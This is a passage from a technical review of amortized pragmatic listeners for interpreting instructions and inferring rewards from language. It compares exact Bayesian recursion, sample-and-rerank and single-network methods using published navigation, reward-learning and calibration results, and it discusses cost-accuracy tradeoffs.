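| "the JetBlue flight" | 2 | 1 |
| "the nonstop flight" | 1 | 2 |
| "the 9:15" | 1.5 | 1.5 |

With alpha = 1, a traveller who wants JetBlue says "the JetBlue flight" with probability 0.51, and one who wants a nonstop flight says it with probability 0.19. After hearing it, L1 assigns a probability of 0.73 to the JetBlue goal. If the traveller expects two more trips instead of one, that probability rises to 0.88. Hearing "the 9:15" leaves the two goals equally likely in every case.

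The flight she asked for fits both goals equally well, so all of this evidence comes from her wording. The evidence also depends on the horizon the listener assumes. In simulations by Sumers and colleagues, a listener who assumed too long a horizon did worse than a literal listener, and treating the horizon as unknown reduced that risk.

### What one network would replace

Those simulations are small, with 39 possible utterances and 84 situations with three actions each. If each of the six features that determine the reward can take any of five values, there are 15,625 possible reward functions. Multiplying every action's probability by its reward, for every utterance and reward function, takes about 154 million multiplications. Since the rewards are linear, storing the average features that each utterance leads to would reduce this to under four million.

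That shortcut isn't available for tasks with several steps. To judge how likely a speaker with a given goal is to give an instruction, the listener has to work out what that speaker would want done, so it has to plan for every candidate goal. If the speaker moves around while talking, the listener may have to revise all of those plans at each step.

An amortized listener would map the utterance and the situation to a distribution over goals in one pass. It would not have to plan for each goal, list alternative utterances, simulate a literal listener's response to each one, or compute the final sum. Training would still involve planning, but each simulated pair requires a plan only for the simulated speaker's goal.

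### Rescoring action sequences with a speaker

The best-known pragmatic instruction followers use sample-and-rerank and are not amortized. In *Unified Pragmatic Models for Generating and Following Instructions*, Fried, Andreas and Klein (2017) trained a listener network to turn instructions into actions and a speaker network to turn actions into instructions, both on human data. At test time, the listener generates 40 action sequences. The system picks the one with the highest weighted product of the listener's probability for the actions and the speaker's probability for the instruction given those actions.

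Several routes fit the instruction "walk along the blue carpet and you pass two objects", and the listener network chose one that was too long. A speaker describing that route would more naturally have said "go to the sofa", so rescoring favoured a shorter route.

They tested the method on SAIL, a collection of directions through virtual hallways, and on three SCONE tasks, in which people give five instructions in a row for moving or mixing objects. The percentages of trials that ended in the right state were:

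| Task | Listener network | With rescoring | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAIL, one sentence, relative start | 68.40 | 71.64 | 3.24 |
| SAIL, one sentence, absolute start | 59.62 | 64.38 | 4.76 |
| SAIL, full directions, relative start | 24.79 | 34.05 | 9.26 |
| SAIL, full directions, absolute start | 13.53 | 24.50 | 10.97 |
| SCONE, beakers | 69.7 | 72.0 | 2.3 |
| SCONE, people | 70.9 | 72.7 | 1.8 |
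| SCONE, shapes | 69.6 | 69.6 | 0.0 |

"Relative" and "absolute" are two conventions for choosing which way the walker faces when the data don't specify it. The gains are largest for full directions, where one early mistake can make the rest of the route wrong.

This system's speaker network builds an instruction word by word, so its probabilities already sum to one over every instruction it could write, and the system doesn't need a list of alternatives. It does sample 40 candidate routes, though, and it can't choose the right route if that route isn't among them.

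The gains from rescoring suggest that this listener network, like that of Monroe and colleagues, had not reached the posterior for the people who supplied its data. Fried and colleagues found that ten listener networks and ten speaker networks together did better than 20 listener networks on all four tasks they tried, by 0.5 to 3.1 points, so the gains don't come simply from using more networks.

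### A navigation system with both methods

*Speaker-Follower Models for Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Fried, Hu and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to photographs of real buildings. It used the Room-to-Room data set, which has 7,189 routes of about ten metres, each with three written instructions averaging 29 words. An agent succeeds if it stops within three metres of the destination.

"Speaker-Follower Models for Vision-and-Language Navigation" used a speaker network to write instructions for 178,000 new routes. The follower network trained on these instructions, then finished training on the human data. At test time, the speaker rescored up to 40 candidate routes, almost entirely by the probability it gave to the instruction for each route.

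The second use comes close to the recipe for an amortized listener, and its target is the posterior that rescoring with the same speaker approximates at test time. The experiment therefore gives a rough comparison between learning an inference in advance and computing it for each query. The success rates, in percent, in buildings that the agent had not seen during training were:

| Follower | Without rescoring | With rescoring |
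|---|---|---|
| Turns in small steps, human data only | 19.9 | 34.5 |
| Turns in small steps, with synthetic instructions | 24.6 | 39.3 |
| Panoramic view, human data only | 31.2 | 49.5 |
| Panoramic view, with synthetic instructions | 35.5 | 54.6 |

Training the follower on synthetic instructions added between four and five points without rescoring, while rescoring added at least 14. Rescoring helped just as much after this training, so the follower had learned little of what the speaker could contribute.

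The comparison is unfair to the trained follower in some respects. The speaker always wrote its most probable instruction instead of sampling one, so the follower saw little of the variety in how people describe a route. All the new routes came from buildings already in the training set. Rescoring also includes a search, which lets the agent look ahead along many routes before choosing one. Search without the speaker raised the small-step follower's success rate from 24.6% to 30.5%, and adding the speaker's scores raised it to 39.3%. The speaker's scores therefore added 8.8 points at test time, still nearly twice the gain from the synthetic instructions.

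The search would also require a physical robot to travel a long way. For a public competition that required physically plausible movement, Fried and colleagues had the agent walk between the candidate routes. It succeeded in 53.5% of trials, compared with 25.3% for the best earlier system and 86.4% for people, but its average path was 1,257 metres long.

The speaker that wrote the synthetic instructions was trained only to imitate people, not to make sure the follower would understand. In *FOAM*, Dou and Peng (2022) kept updating the speaker according to how well the follower did on human-labelled routes, and they report better navigation than strong baselines on two data sets. This brings the training data closer to what a listener-aware speaker would write. But the instructions may still differ from those S1 would choose, because this speaker learns to write instructions that are useful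 for training the follower, whereas S1 chooses one that will get the listener to the goal now.

### A single network that learns rewards from feedback

*Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020) reports the closest test of a single network for reward inference. A learner steered a robot around a screen for eight seconds, collecting coloured shapes worth between −10 and 10 points. An object's colour determined whether its value was positive or negative, and its shape determined the magnitude. A teacher, who could see the values, then sent chat messages, and the pair repeated this over ten levels.

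The 104 pairs produced 1,040 messages. Most episodes contained praise or criticism of what the learner had just done, about a third contained descriptions such as "I think Yellow is bad", and only 6% contained a statement of what the learner should have done instead.

They built three artificial learners from these data. The "literal" learner uses standard sentiment software to measure how positive a message is, identifies the features the message refers to, and fits the reward weights by Bayesian linear regression. After "good job", for example, it raises the weights of the objects it has just collected.

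The "pragmatic" learner adds two handwritten rules. It treats a neutral mention such as "pink circles" as praise, and it lowers the weights of features the teacher did not mention. These rules imitate conclusions recursive reasoning might reach, but the learner never models a speaker.

The third learner is an amortized listener, a small neural network that takes the words of a message and the features of the objects collected, and returns nine reward weights in one pass. Sumers and colleagues trained it on 388 episodes from 98 teachers, and created more episodes from these by swapping colours and shapes, along with the matching words, to fit all 36 possible reward functions.

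They then paired 148 new people with the artificial learners. The average scores, as percentages of the highest possible score, were:

| Learner | Replayed human messages | Live teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 30.6 | 34.7 |
| Neural network | 25.3 | 35.0 |
| Pragmatic | 38.2 | 42.8 |
| Human | | 44.3 |

With live teachers, the network tied with the literal learner and did much worse than the pragmatic one. In a regression over both columns, the network was 11.5 points behind the pragmatic learner (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 19.4). Unlike the models, the human learners could see their scores, which gave them an advantage.

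With enough data from people, the network should have learned regularities like the two handwritten rules without anyone stating them. But it had only 388 episodes, and it averages its word representations, which discards word order. It mishandled negative descriptions, which were rare in the data.

The network's training loss may also have limited its performance. The loss is squared error, so the network's best output is the posterior mean. The mean is enough for acting on one message, since the expected reward of a set of objects depends only on the mean weights. But combining several messages also requires knowing which weights each message was informative about, and the mean doesn't include that information.

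To combine messages, Sumers and colleagues treat each predicted weight as a measurement with the same fixed noise. Suppose the network predicts 9 for pink squares after one message and 0 after a second message about something else. With a prior variance of 25 and a noise variance of 0.5, the estimate rises to 8.8 and then falls to 4.5, although the teacher's view of pink squares has not changed. A listener that returned a full distribution could leave the unmentioned weights nearly unchanged. Nobody has tested how much of the network's deficit the fixed noise explains.

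### Flight preferences from a traveller's words

Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, studied real versions of the flight example. One player had a hidden reward function with eight weights and described the flight she wanted out of three. The other player booked it and tried to learn her preferences well enough to choose unaided in later rounds. They collected 2,568 utterances in 813 games and kept the 91 highest-scoring games for evaluation, so the test speakers communicated unusually well.

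Their listener inverts a model of a speaker who cares equally about getting the right flight booked now and describing her preferences in general. The system scores how likely this speaker would be to produce her utterance, compared with a fixed set of short utterances from the training data, and samples from the resulting posterior over reward functions. It repeats this inference for every query, so it isn't amortized.

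The measure was how often the inferred preferences picked the best flight from 1,000 random sets of three, where guessing would be right a third of the time. An appendix adds two models that infer the reward directly from the utterance:

| Listener | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Both motives | 59.1% |
| Describing preferences only | 57.8% |
| Getting the right flight only | 52.8% |
| Direct, using the speaker's scores | 53.6% |
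| Direct, trained to predict the reward | 52.7% |

The last model is an amortized listener trained on human utterances with the standard loss. The appendix describes the direct models as alternatives to the listener that considers only descriptions, but its table lists them alongside the full model. The description-only listener is the fairer comparison, because the full model also uses the list of flights on offer. Compared with that listener, direct training lowered the score by about five points.

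The other direct model shows where some of the loss comes from. Let f(w, u) be the network's score for how well an utterance fits a reward function. Turning these scores into a speaker and then applying Bayes' rule with a flat prior gives

$$L(w \mid u) \propto \exp\big(f(w,u)\big)\,c(w), \qquad c(w) = \frac{1}{\sum_{u'} \exp\big(f(w,u')\big)}$$

The direct model uses the same scores but omits c(w), the column factor that let a single ranking reproduce L1 in programming by example. Omitting it lowered performance by 4.2 points. The set of alternatives here is the same for every query, so c(w) is fixed for each reward function w. If each weight takes one of five values, as in the game, there are 390,625 reward functions, and an ordinary computer could store c(w) for all of them. That would amortize most of the pragmatic step for this listener without new training. The full model is harder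 to compress because the available flights change every round.

These results are evidence against training a direct listener on a few hundred human games, but they do not show how well one would do with simulated data. Lin and colleagues already had a speaker that could produce an utterance for any reward function, but they did not use it to generate training pairs.

### Planning for each goal with CLIPS

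Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, carry out the explicit computation almost in full. Their system, CLIPS, assumes that the person has a joint plan for herself and the assistant. For each possible goal, it computes a joint plan, extracts the important actions, and considers the commands she might form from a few of them. A language model then scores how likely each command is to produce the words she used. CLIPS combines these scores with how well her movements fit the plan, and chooses the action with the lowest expected cost over all the goals.

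In one gridworld problem, the person asks for a red key when three are available, and CLIPS fetches the one that fits the goal her movements suggest. In another, she asks for one red key but needs two, and CLIPS brings both. In a simulated household, she puts three plates on the table and asks for forks and knives. A pragmatic assistant should bring three of each.

The speaker in CLIPS is simpler than S1 because she mentions a random selection of her important actions rather than the ones that would best distinguish her goal. Most of the pragmatic reasoning comes from the planning, since a request for a key that leads nowhere wouldn't fit any sensible plan.

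The average probability given to the true goal was:

| Method | Gridworld | Household |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Instruction without her movements | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Her movements without the instruction | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4V answering directly | 0.29 | |
| People | 0.67 | |

The gridworld has four possible goals, so guessing at random would score 0.25. CLIPS also agreed closely with the average judgments of 100 people (r = 0.93), while GPT-4V, a language model that accepts images, hardly agreed with them (r = 0.10). But GPT-4V is now an old model, and it was given a single frame and no worked examples. Its result shows that answering directly worked poorly in early 2024, but is weak evidence about current models.

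CLIPS isn't amortized, except for the language model that turns commands into words. It lists every goal and plans for each one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that this breaks down when there are many goals, plans and commands, and they propose sampling as the remedy.

Newer work has not settled whether explicit inference still beats a direct answer. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) reports higher overall accuracy for inverse planning than for other text models, including plain GPT-4, on 300 scenarios of a person searching an apartment. Its listener infers goals from actions, with no instruction to interpret. By contrast, *CEMIR vs. FISER* (2026) describes Tomcat, a language model that reasons in words from a few worked examples and matched human participants at interpreting incomplete instructions. CLIPS also did at least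 as well as people, but on a different task, so the two results don't show which method is better.

Direct answers were less reliable in *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026), which asked several language models to name all of a person's goals, including some she had not told the robot. Success varied, and an answer counted as wrong if it missed or added even one goal. Such errors would matter less to an assistant that used a posterior over goals, because it can often act well without knowing every goal exactly.

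### Distilling a Bayesian assistant

Some recent work trains language models to imitate an explicit Bayesian reasoner. In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026), the teacher is a program that keeps approximate beliefs about a user and asks the questions it expects to learn most from. The student learns both the teacher's actions and its beliefs. To recommend a film, it writes down estimates of the user's eight preference weights and the value of every candidate, then picks the one with the highest value. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) examines models fine-tuned on the decisions of a Bayesian assistant that infers a hidden preference. Its probes, small classifiers that read a network's internal state, recovered far more information after fine-tuning than before.

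Both are distillation in the ordinary sense, and both treat a user's preferences as the hypothesis to infer. But in the film task the user only chooses between two options the system offers. She doesn't choose her words, so the student has no alternative utterances to reason about.

Almost no one seems to have tried distilling a pragmatic listener for freely worded instructions. The amortized listeners for rewards were trained on a few hundred human games, and the navigation follower learned from a speaker model that imitated people. The gridworld that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used would suit a first attempt, because it has only four goals and the posterior can be computed exactly. A researcher could simulate speakers who choose instructions based on the behaviour those instructions will produce, train a network on the simulated data, and compare its probabilities with the exact posterior.

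An assistant that treats its own past actions as evidence about a person's goal can go wrong. If it has stood still so far, for example, it may infer that the goal requires no help. CLIPS avoids this by updating its beliefs only on what the person does. A network trained on simulated episodes would make the same mistake if the simulated assistant already knew the goal, because the network would learn to infer the goal from the assistant's movements. In real use, those movements would depend on the network's own guesses, and the network would treat them as evidence for those guesses. The simulated assistant should therefore choose its actions without knowing the goal.

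## How closely trained networks match the exact posterior

A listener can choose the right program and still assign it far too high a probability, so no single measure shows how close the listener comes to L1. Task accuracy measures how often its top choice is the program the speaker meant. Agreement measures how often its top choice, or its top few, match L1's. The KL divergence from L1 compares the full distributions. Calibration compares the listener's probabilities with how often it is right, so a calibrated listener is right in 70% of the cases where it assigns a probability of 70%.

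### Four listeners for four strings

In the four-pattern game, imagine a network that always makes L1's first choice but gives it a probability of 0.99 whenever more than one pattern matches. After the string 01, it gives `0+1{1}` 0.99 where L1 gives 0.74. The answer is the same, but the divergence from L1 is

$$0.737\log\frac{0.737}{0.99} + 0.263\log\frac{0.263}{0.01} \approx 0.64 \text{ nats}$$

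The large term comes from `0+1*`, which L1 considers 26 times as likely as the network does. Averaged over all the strings that S1 would type, with ties broken at random, this network compares with three other listeners as follows:

| Listener | Accuracy | Agreement with L1's first choice | Average confidence in first choice | Average KL from L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 76% | 100% | 76% | 0 |
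| Overconfident network | 76% | 100% | 99% | 0.62 |
| Literal network | 49% | 49% | 49% | 0.19 |
| Network that ignores the string | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.80 |

KL divergence distinguishes the overconfident network from L1, but accuracy and agreement don't. The overconfident network also scores much worse on KL divergence than the literal network, even though it is right far more often.

The literal network is perfectly calibrated overall, because when two patterns match, it gives each 50%, and one of the two is always right. However, it doesn't use the evidence in the speaker's choice of string. The resulting errors cancel out when all patterns are checked together, but checking each pattern separately would reveal them. After 01 or 0, the network gives `0+1*` a probability of 50%, but only 21% of the simulated users who type those strings want that pattern.

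Overconfidence matters for an assistant that can ask a question before acting, though it does no harm to a system that must always answer at once. Suppose running the wrong program incurs a loss of 1, while asking a question incurs a loss of 0.1 and always identifies the right program. The assistant should then act only when it is more than 90% sure. After 01, L1 would ask, with a loss of 0.1, but the overconfident network would run `0+1{1}`, with an expected loss of 0.26.

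KL divergence alone doesn't predict whether an assistant will ask or act. After 01, a network that gives `0+1{1}` a probability of 0.5 and one that gives it 0.905 are both 0.117 nats from L1, but the first would ask and the second would act.

### What the pragmatic studies measured

Most studies of amortized pragmatic listeners evaluate them by communication success. The user studies of PraX and of the distilled rankings counted how often people got the program they wanted, and the navigation experiments counted how often the agent reached its destination. Monroe and colleagues reported perplexity for their color listeners, but they measured it against what the speakers meant, so it includes both the listener's own error and uncertainty that no listener could remove.

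Pu and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison with the exact posterior, because they ran exact L1 alongside their rankings. They aimed to reproduce L1's top few answers, and they compared success rates on replayed games. They could not have compared probabilities, because a ranking doesn't assign any.

None of these studies appears to report a trained listener's calibration or its KL divergence from exact L1. Measuring the divergence would take little extra work where exact L1 is available, as in the grid domain. The divergence can't be measured in PraX's domain, where exact L1 is unavailable, but calibration can still be tested there.

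### Checking calibration without the exact posterior

Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, describe a test that needs only simulated data. Applied to a pragmatic listener, it has four steps:

1. Draw a hypothesis from the prior and an utterance for it from the modelled speaker.
2. Give the utterance to the listener and draw, say, 99 hypotheses from its answer.
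3. Score every hypothesis by some number, such as how many strings a pattern matches. Count how many of the 99 draws score lower than the true hypothesis. This count is its rank, from 0 to 99.
4. Repeat many times and plot a histogram of the ranks.

If the listener is exact, the true hypothesis is equally likely to take any rank because, given the utterance, it is a draw from the exact posterior, just like the other 99 draws. Programs often have equal scores, so ties must be broken at random.

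The shape of the histogram shows how the listener's distributions are wrong. If they are too narrow, the histogram is U-shaped, because the truth falls at the edge of the listener's draws too often. If they are too wide, it has a hump in the middle. A slope means the draws score too high or too low on average.

The literal network fails this test in the four-pattern game. With one draw instead of 99, and each pattern scored by the number of strings it matches, the network draws a looser pattern than the speaker meant 40% of the time and a tighter one 11% of the time. For L1, the two percentages would be equal.

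Talts and colleagues warn against the more obvious test of simulating data from one known true value and checking whether the method recovers it. An exact method can fail this test if the data happen to be unusual, and a method whose posteriors are far too wide can pass because they cover almost any value.

Their own test can also miss a bad network. One that ignores the utterance and returns the prior will pass, because the true hypothesis was drawn from the prior. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) adds a second check for this. Its reference posteriors had flat rank histograms, and their 90% intervals contained the truth 90% of the time. The posterior means also tracked the true values closely, with median correlations of at least 0.94. For a pragmatic listener, checking that the average loss is well below that of the prior would be enough.

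Like any test on simulated pairs, this one also can't reveal errors in the simulated speaker, such as alternatives that PraX's sampling misses.

### Overconfidence in neural posterior estimation

Scientists who work with simulators have the same training problem as the designer of an amortized listener. For example, they can simulate an epidemic from a chosen infection rate, but need to infer the rate from an observed outbreak. Neural posterior estimation trains a network to make this inference from simulated pairs of rates and outbreaks, using the same loss as an amortized listener.

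In *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?* (2021), Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues tested this method and six others on seven problems, from toy examples to gravitational waves. For each simulated observation, they found the smallest region that held a given share of the estimated posterior probability and checked whether the true value lay inside. A 90% region should contain the true value 90% of the time. If it does so less often, the method is overconfident.

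Every method was overconfident on at least one problem. The training sets ranged from 1,024 to 131,072 simulations. Overconfidence tended to be worse with smaller sets, but larger sets did not always prevent it.

A network trained with this loss can be overconfident if it has plenty of capacity but too little data. The usual account, in which the loss makes answers too spread out, applies to networks with too little capacity. Suppose a series of five strings occurs once in the training set, paired with one program. A network that memorizes the pair will give that program a probability near 1, however many other programs fit the strings. Most long series in programming by example will be this rare, so an amortized listener could well be overconfident when users have given the most examples.

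Hermans and colleagues found that averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks gave consistently higher coverage than a single network did on average, although the combination could still be overconfident. Another remedy is to relabel a network's credible regions after training. If its 95% regions contain the true value 90% of the time, they can serve as its 90% regions.

Amortization makes such checks practical because a trained network can process thousands of test queries with little computation, while a non-amortized method has to repeat its whole procedure for each observation. Evaluating an amortized method on the common benchmarks took about 200 days of processor time on average, compared with 2,800 for a non-amortized one.

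Hermans and colleagues argue that scientists should prefer approximations that err toward too much uncertainty, because wrongly excluding a true value can misdirect research. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) repeats the argument and calls avoiding overconfidence a more realistic goal than perfect accuracy. The argument also applies to an assistant whose mistakes have serious consequences. But extra uncertainty isn't harmless in a pragmatic listener, since the literal network's excess uncertainty lowers accuracy by 27 points in the four-pattern game.

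### Small transformers and known posteriors

Under good conditions the errors can be very small. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* tests transformers on problems with exact solutions. In one, a sequence gradually reveals a one-to-one pairing of 20 inputs with 20 outputs, and the network predicts the output paired with the next input. The exact answer gives equal probability to each output not yet used. In another, the network tracks a changing hidden state using only noisy observations.

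Transformers with about 2.7 million parameters had an average KL divergence of 0.0008 nats on the first problem and 0.0001 on the second. A smaller transformer had a divergence of 0.034 nats on a regression problem, where the unknown quantities are continuous.

The first two figures give the divergence from the network to the exact posterior, the reverse of the direction in the training loss. The reverse direction penalizes overconfidence less. After 01, for example, the network that answers 0.99 would be 0.26 nats from L1 instead of 0.64. The figure for the second problem also conflicts with the paper's total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions) of 0.018. That distance implies a divergence of at least 0.0006 nats, so one of the two numbers must be wrong, though the network's error is tiny either way.

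How closely a network matches the exact posterior depends on the training set-up. On the hidden-state problem, the best transformer was off from the exact entropy by an average of 0.000075 bits. Another transformer of about the same size, which the paper uses to compare architectures, was off by 0.049 bits, more than 600 times as much.

### Language models that imitate a Bayesian assistant

Language models adapted to a similar task match the exact posterior less closely. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) uses a simplified version of the flight game. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights to a simulated user, who then reveals which one she prefers. There are only 624 possible sets of preferences, so a program, which the paper calls the Bayesian Assistant, can compute the exact posterior.

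They fine-tuned one copy of each language model on the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations and another on the flights that users actually preferred. Accuracy on new flights after five rounds was:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Trained on users' choices | Trained on the Bayesian Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |
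| Exact Bayesian Assistant | | | 81% |

The models trained on the Bayesian Assistant matched its recommendations about 80% of the time. They also did better than the other copies on hotel recommendations and online shopping, which were not part of their fine-tuning.

With limited data, a network learns better from the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations, which are educated guesses, than from users' actual choices. A single choice is a noisy signal, especially in early rounds when nothing could have predicted it, and the recommendation removes much of that noise. With unlimited data, the loss identity implies that users' choices would lead a network to the exact probabilities, and so to the same recommendations.

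*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* measures how closely the probabilities of these models match the Bayesian Assistant's. For Gemma, the results were:

| Measure | Trained on users' choices | Trained on the Bayesian Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Same recommendation as the Bayesian Assistant | 69% | 84% |
| KL divergence when the recommendation matches | 0.26 | 0.10 |
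| KL divergence when it differs | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| Correlation with the Bayesian Assistant's uncertainty | 0.30 | 0.61 |

Weighted by how often each case occurs, the two divergences average about 0.14 nats for the model with the Bayesian teacher and 0.46 for the other model. This comparison is somewhat generous to the models. Its reference distribution converts each flight's expected value into a probability, and the researchers sharpened it because the language models were more decisive than the Bayesian Assistant. The training should produce this decisiveness, because a network that learns from recommendations minimizes its loss by putting all its probability on the recommended flight, however uncertain its teacher was.

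Most of the remaining error seems to lie in the model's estimates of the user's preferences. Reading these estimates from Gemma's internal state and calculating the best flight from them raised agreement with the Bayesian Assistant only from 84% to 86%. For the model trained on users' choices, the same procedure raised agreement from 69% to 78%, so that model did not use some of the information it had.

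These experiments don't test pragmatic inference. The Bayesian Assistant rules out every set of preferences that conflicts with the user's choices and weights the rest by their prior probabilities, which is what L0 does. The pairing problem also requires only elimination. A network that solves such problems nearly perfectly may or may not also learn to account for what the speaker could have said instead.

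### Whether a language model already is a pragmatic listener

Language models have trained on far more human communication than any of these specialized networks. One can argue that this has already made them amortized pragmatic listeners:

1. A language model minimizes its training loss by giving each continuation of a text the probability it has in human writing.
2. People choose their words in light of what else they could have said.
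3. What a writer meant affects what comes next, so predicting the next words well requires inferring the meaning.
4. Current models are close enough to the minimum for their answers to reflect that inference.

The first premise follows from the loss identity. The second is roughly true, but a perfect model would then match the posterior for human writers rather than L1, as a listener trained on human games would.

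The third premise is weaker. The review *Everything Is Prediction* expresses it as a formula, in which z is the hidden concept behind a text:

$$p(\text{next word} \mid \text{text}) = \sum_z p(\text{next word} \mid z)\; p(z \mid \text{text})$$

Training constrains only the left side. If two meanings would lead to the same next words, a model can assign them the wrong probabilities without increasing its training loss. Some texts provide evidence of what a speaker meant, such as a story in which a man mentions his creased shirt and his wife fetches the iron, but many don't.

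On the fourth premise, the same review reports that real language models only partly pass two tests of Bayesian consistency. The first test is whether a model's current prediction equals the average of its predictions after seeing more data, where that data is drawn from the model's own predictions. The second is whether its predictions stay the same when the examples in a prompt are reordered. The second test has to be applied carefully to pragmatic listeners, because incremental L1 is itself slightly sensitive to order.

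Direct comparisons with RSA are also unfavourable, though they concern speakers rather than listeners. *Are LLMs good pragmatic speakers?* (2024) compares a language model's scores for possible descriptions of an object with those of RSA speakers. The scores did not align strongly at any value of alpha, and the model preferred literal descriptions to pragmatic ones. The correlations were positive when the comparison was limited to the descriptions of one object at a time. But scores can correlate well merely because both speakers avoid false descriptions, and a high rank correlation does not show that the model is calibrated.

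Language models look better as listeners. *On the Same Wavelength?* tested them on a party game, and the strongest models interpreted clues about as accurately as people did. This makes it plausible that a language model is a pragmatic listener for human writers, but the evidence is about accuracy, and nobody seems to have compared a model's probabilities with those of an exact L1.

### Better at judging than at speaking

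Sieker and Zarrieß (2026), in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, directly compared how well 14 language models produce suitable responses as speakers and how well they judge the suitability of given responses as listeners. They used three tasks. One involved questions with false assumptions, such as "How old is the current king of France?" Another required a choice between phrases such as "a sun" and "the sun", and the third required a conclusion that followed from some premises.

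Many models were better listeners than speakers. As a speaker, Mistral-7B objected to only 2% of one set of false assumptions, but as a listener it judged over 30% of responses correctly. In the word-choice task, Qwen-3-14B was 56 points more accurate as a listener. Some of the strongest models were better speakers. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the right word every time but were 14 and 18 points less accurate at judging, and GPT-4.1 was 28 points better at completing conclusions than at judging them.

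Part of the listeners' advantage may come from the design. With false assumptions, the listener's prompt stated the assumption and included guidelines for judging, while the speakers had no special instructions. In the reasoning task, a listener who guesses between true and false is right about half the time, whereas a speaker must produce a suitable color. Comparing individual items is more informative. In the word-choice task, most models were less likely to produce the right word on items they had judged correctly, so the two abilities seem to be separate.

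This could be a problem for a listener that applies Bayes' rule to its own model's utterance probabilities, since those probabilities seem a poor basis for interpretation if the model speaks badly. But Sieker and Zarrieß's results don't test such a listener, because their listeners judge whether a response is appropriate and never infer what a speaker meant.

A derived listener can also be good when its speaker's most probable message is useless. Suppose a speaker in the four-pattern game answers "I don't know" 70% of the time, whatever the pattern, and otherwise chooses strings exactly as S1 does. It is still 2.8 times as likely to produce 01 for `0+1{1}` as for `0+1*`, so Bayes' rule gives `0+1{1}` the same probability given 01 as before, 0.74.

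Conversely, a speaker that always types the best string never makes a mistake, but the listener derived from it is overconfident, like a network trained on such a speaker's messages. After 001, that listener assigns probability 1 to `0{2}1+`, although 35% of S1's users who type that string want something else. A derived listener requires a speaker with the right ratio between the probabilities of one utterance under different meanings, and a speaker's accuracy does not measure this ratio.

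## What is gained in speed and lost in accuracy

A designer can compute a pragmatic inference exactly, approximate it from samples at test time, or train a network to answer in a single pass. These options differ in how much of the work comes before the first query:

| Method | One-off cost | Cost per query |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recursion | Filling in the lexicon | About \|W\|² × \|U\| operations, less with caching |
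| Sample-and-rerank | Training a speaker network and a listener network | Drawing and scoring a set of alternatives |
| Single pass | Usually both of those networks, plus simulated data and a further network | One run of the network |

### When the preparation pays for itself

Let F be the cost of preparing the network, and let c_slow and c_fast be the costs of one query with the old method and with the network. The network has saved as much as it cost after N queries, where

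$$N = \frac{F}{c_{\text{slow}} - c_{\text{fast}}}$$

As an invented example, suppose that preparing the network takes 10 hours, and that each query takes 10 seconds with the exact recursion and 0.01 seconds with the network. The network then makes up its preparation time after about 3,600 queries (36,000 seconds of preparation divided by 9.99 seconds saved per query). Making the network ten times faster would lower that number by only about three.

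The exact recursion also needs ten hours to answer 3,600 queries. If the designer spent all ten hours computing soft labels, the network would have to answer about as many queries as it had training labels before it saved any time overall.

The network needs many more queries to break even when the old method is already fast. If sample-and-rerank takes half a second per query, the same network breaks even after about 73,500.

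The formula assumes that both methods are equally accurate. Suppose instead that the user needs a minute to correct each wrong answer. A network that is wrong 5 percentage points more often than the exact recursion then adds an average of 3 seconds of correction time per query and breaks even after about 5,150 queries. If it is wrong 14 points more often, which was the gap between the compiled speaker and explicit reasoning, it breaks even after about 22,600. Above 17 points, it never breaks even. Compared with the half-second sampler, an accuracy loss of 0.8 points cancels the whole time saving.

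These sums count an hour of preparation the same as an hour of waiting. But preparation can run overnight with nobody waiting, so a designer may reasonably accept a network that takes more computing time to prepare than it ever saves.

### How accuracy grows with the number of samples

Andreas and Klein measured how often people picked the right scene when their reasoning speaker chose from different numbers of sampled captions:

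| Captions sampled | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 66% |
| 10 | 75% |
| 100 | 83% |
| 1,000 | 85% |

With one sample, there are no alternatives to compare, so the first row gives the literal speaker's accuracy. Accuracy rises by nine points with 10 samples, another eight with 100, and another two with 1,000. If each figure comes from the 200 pairs in the development set, the last two-point gain is within the noise. Andreas and Klein chose 100 samples.

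Accuracy probably levels off because the listener network's caption scores are sometimes wrong. Drawing more captions raises the chance of including a good one, but also of including a bad one that the network scores too highly.

If accuracy rises steadily with the logarithm of the number of samples, the compiled speaker's 69% accuracy matches that of sampling with about two samples per caption. A designer able to draw even ten samples per caption would have gotten higher accuracy by continuing to sample.

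Language models give a similar result as speakers but not as listeners. In the clue-giving game of *On the Same Wavelength?*, whose scales run from 0 to 100, raising the number of candidate clues from 10 to 32 consistently improved the best speakers. The listeners used one alternative clue for each possible point, and sampling more did not significantly improve them. Their accuracy also depended little on which model wrote the alternatives. Qwen3-32B's average error as a listener was 11.0 points with its own alternatives and 11.3 with those from a model an eighth of its size.

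The paper's explanation is that these listeners start out too confident. If L0 gives one point on the scale a probability of 0.98 and another 0.001, the recursion would have to multiply the second point's odds relative to the first by almost a thousand to change the answer. No realistic set of alternatives does that.

### A speaker trained through a fixed listener

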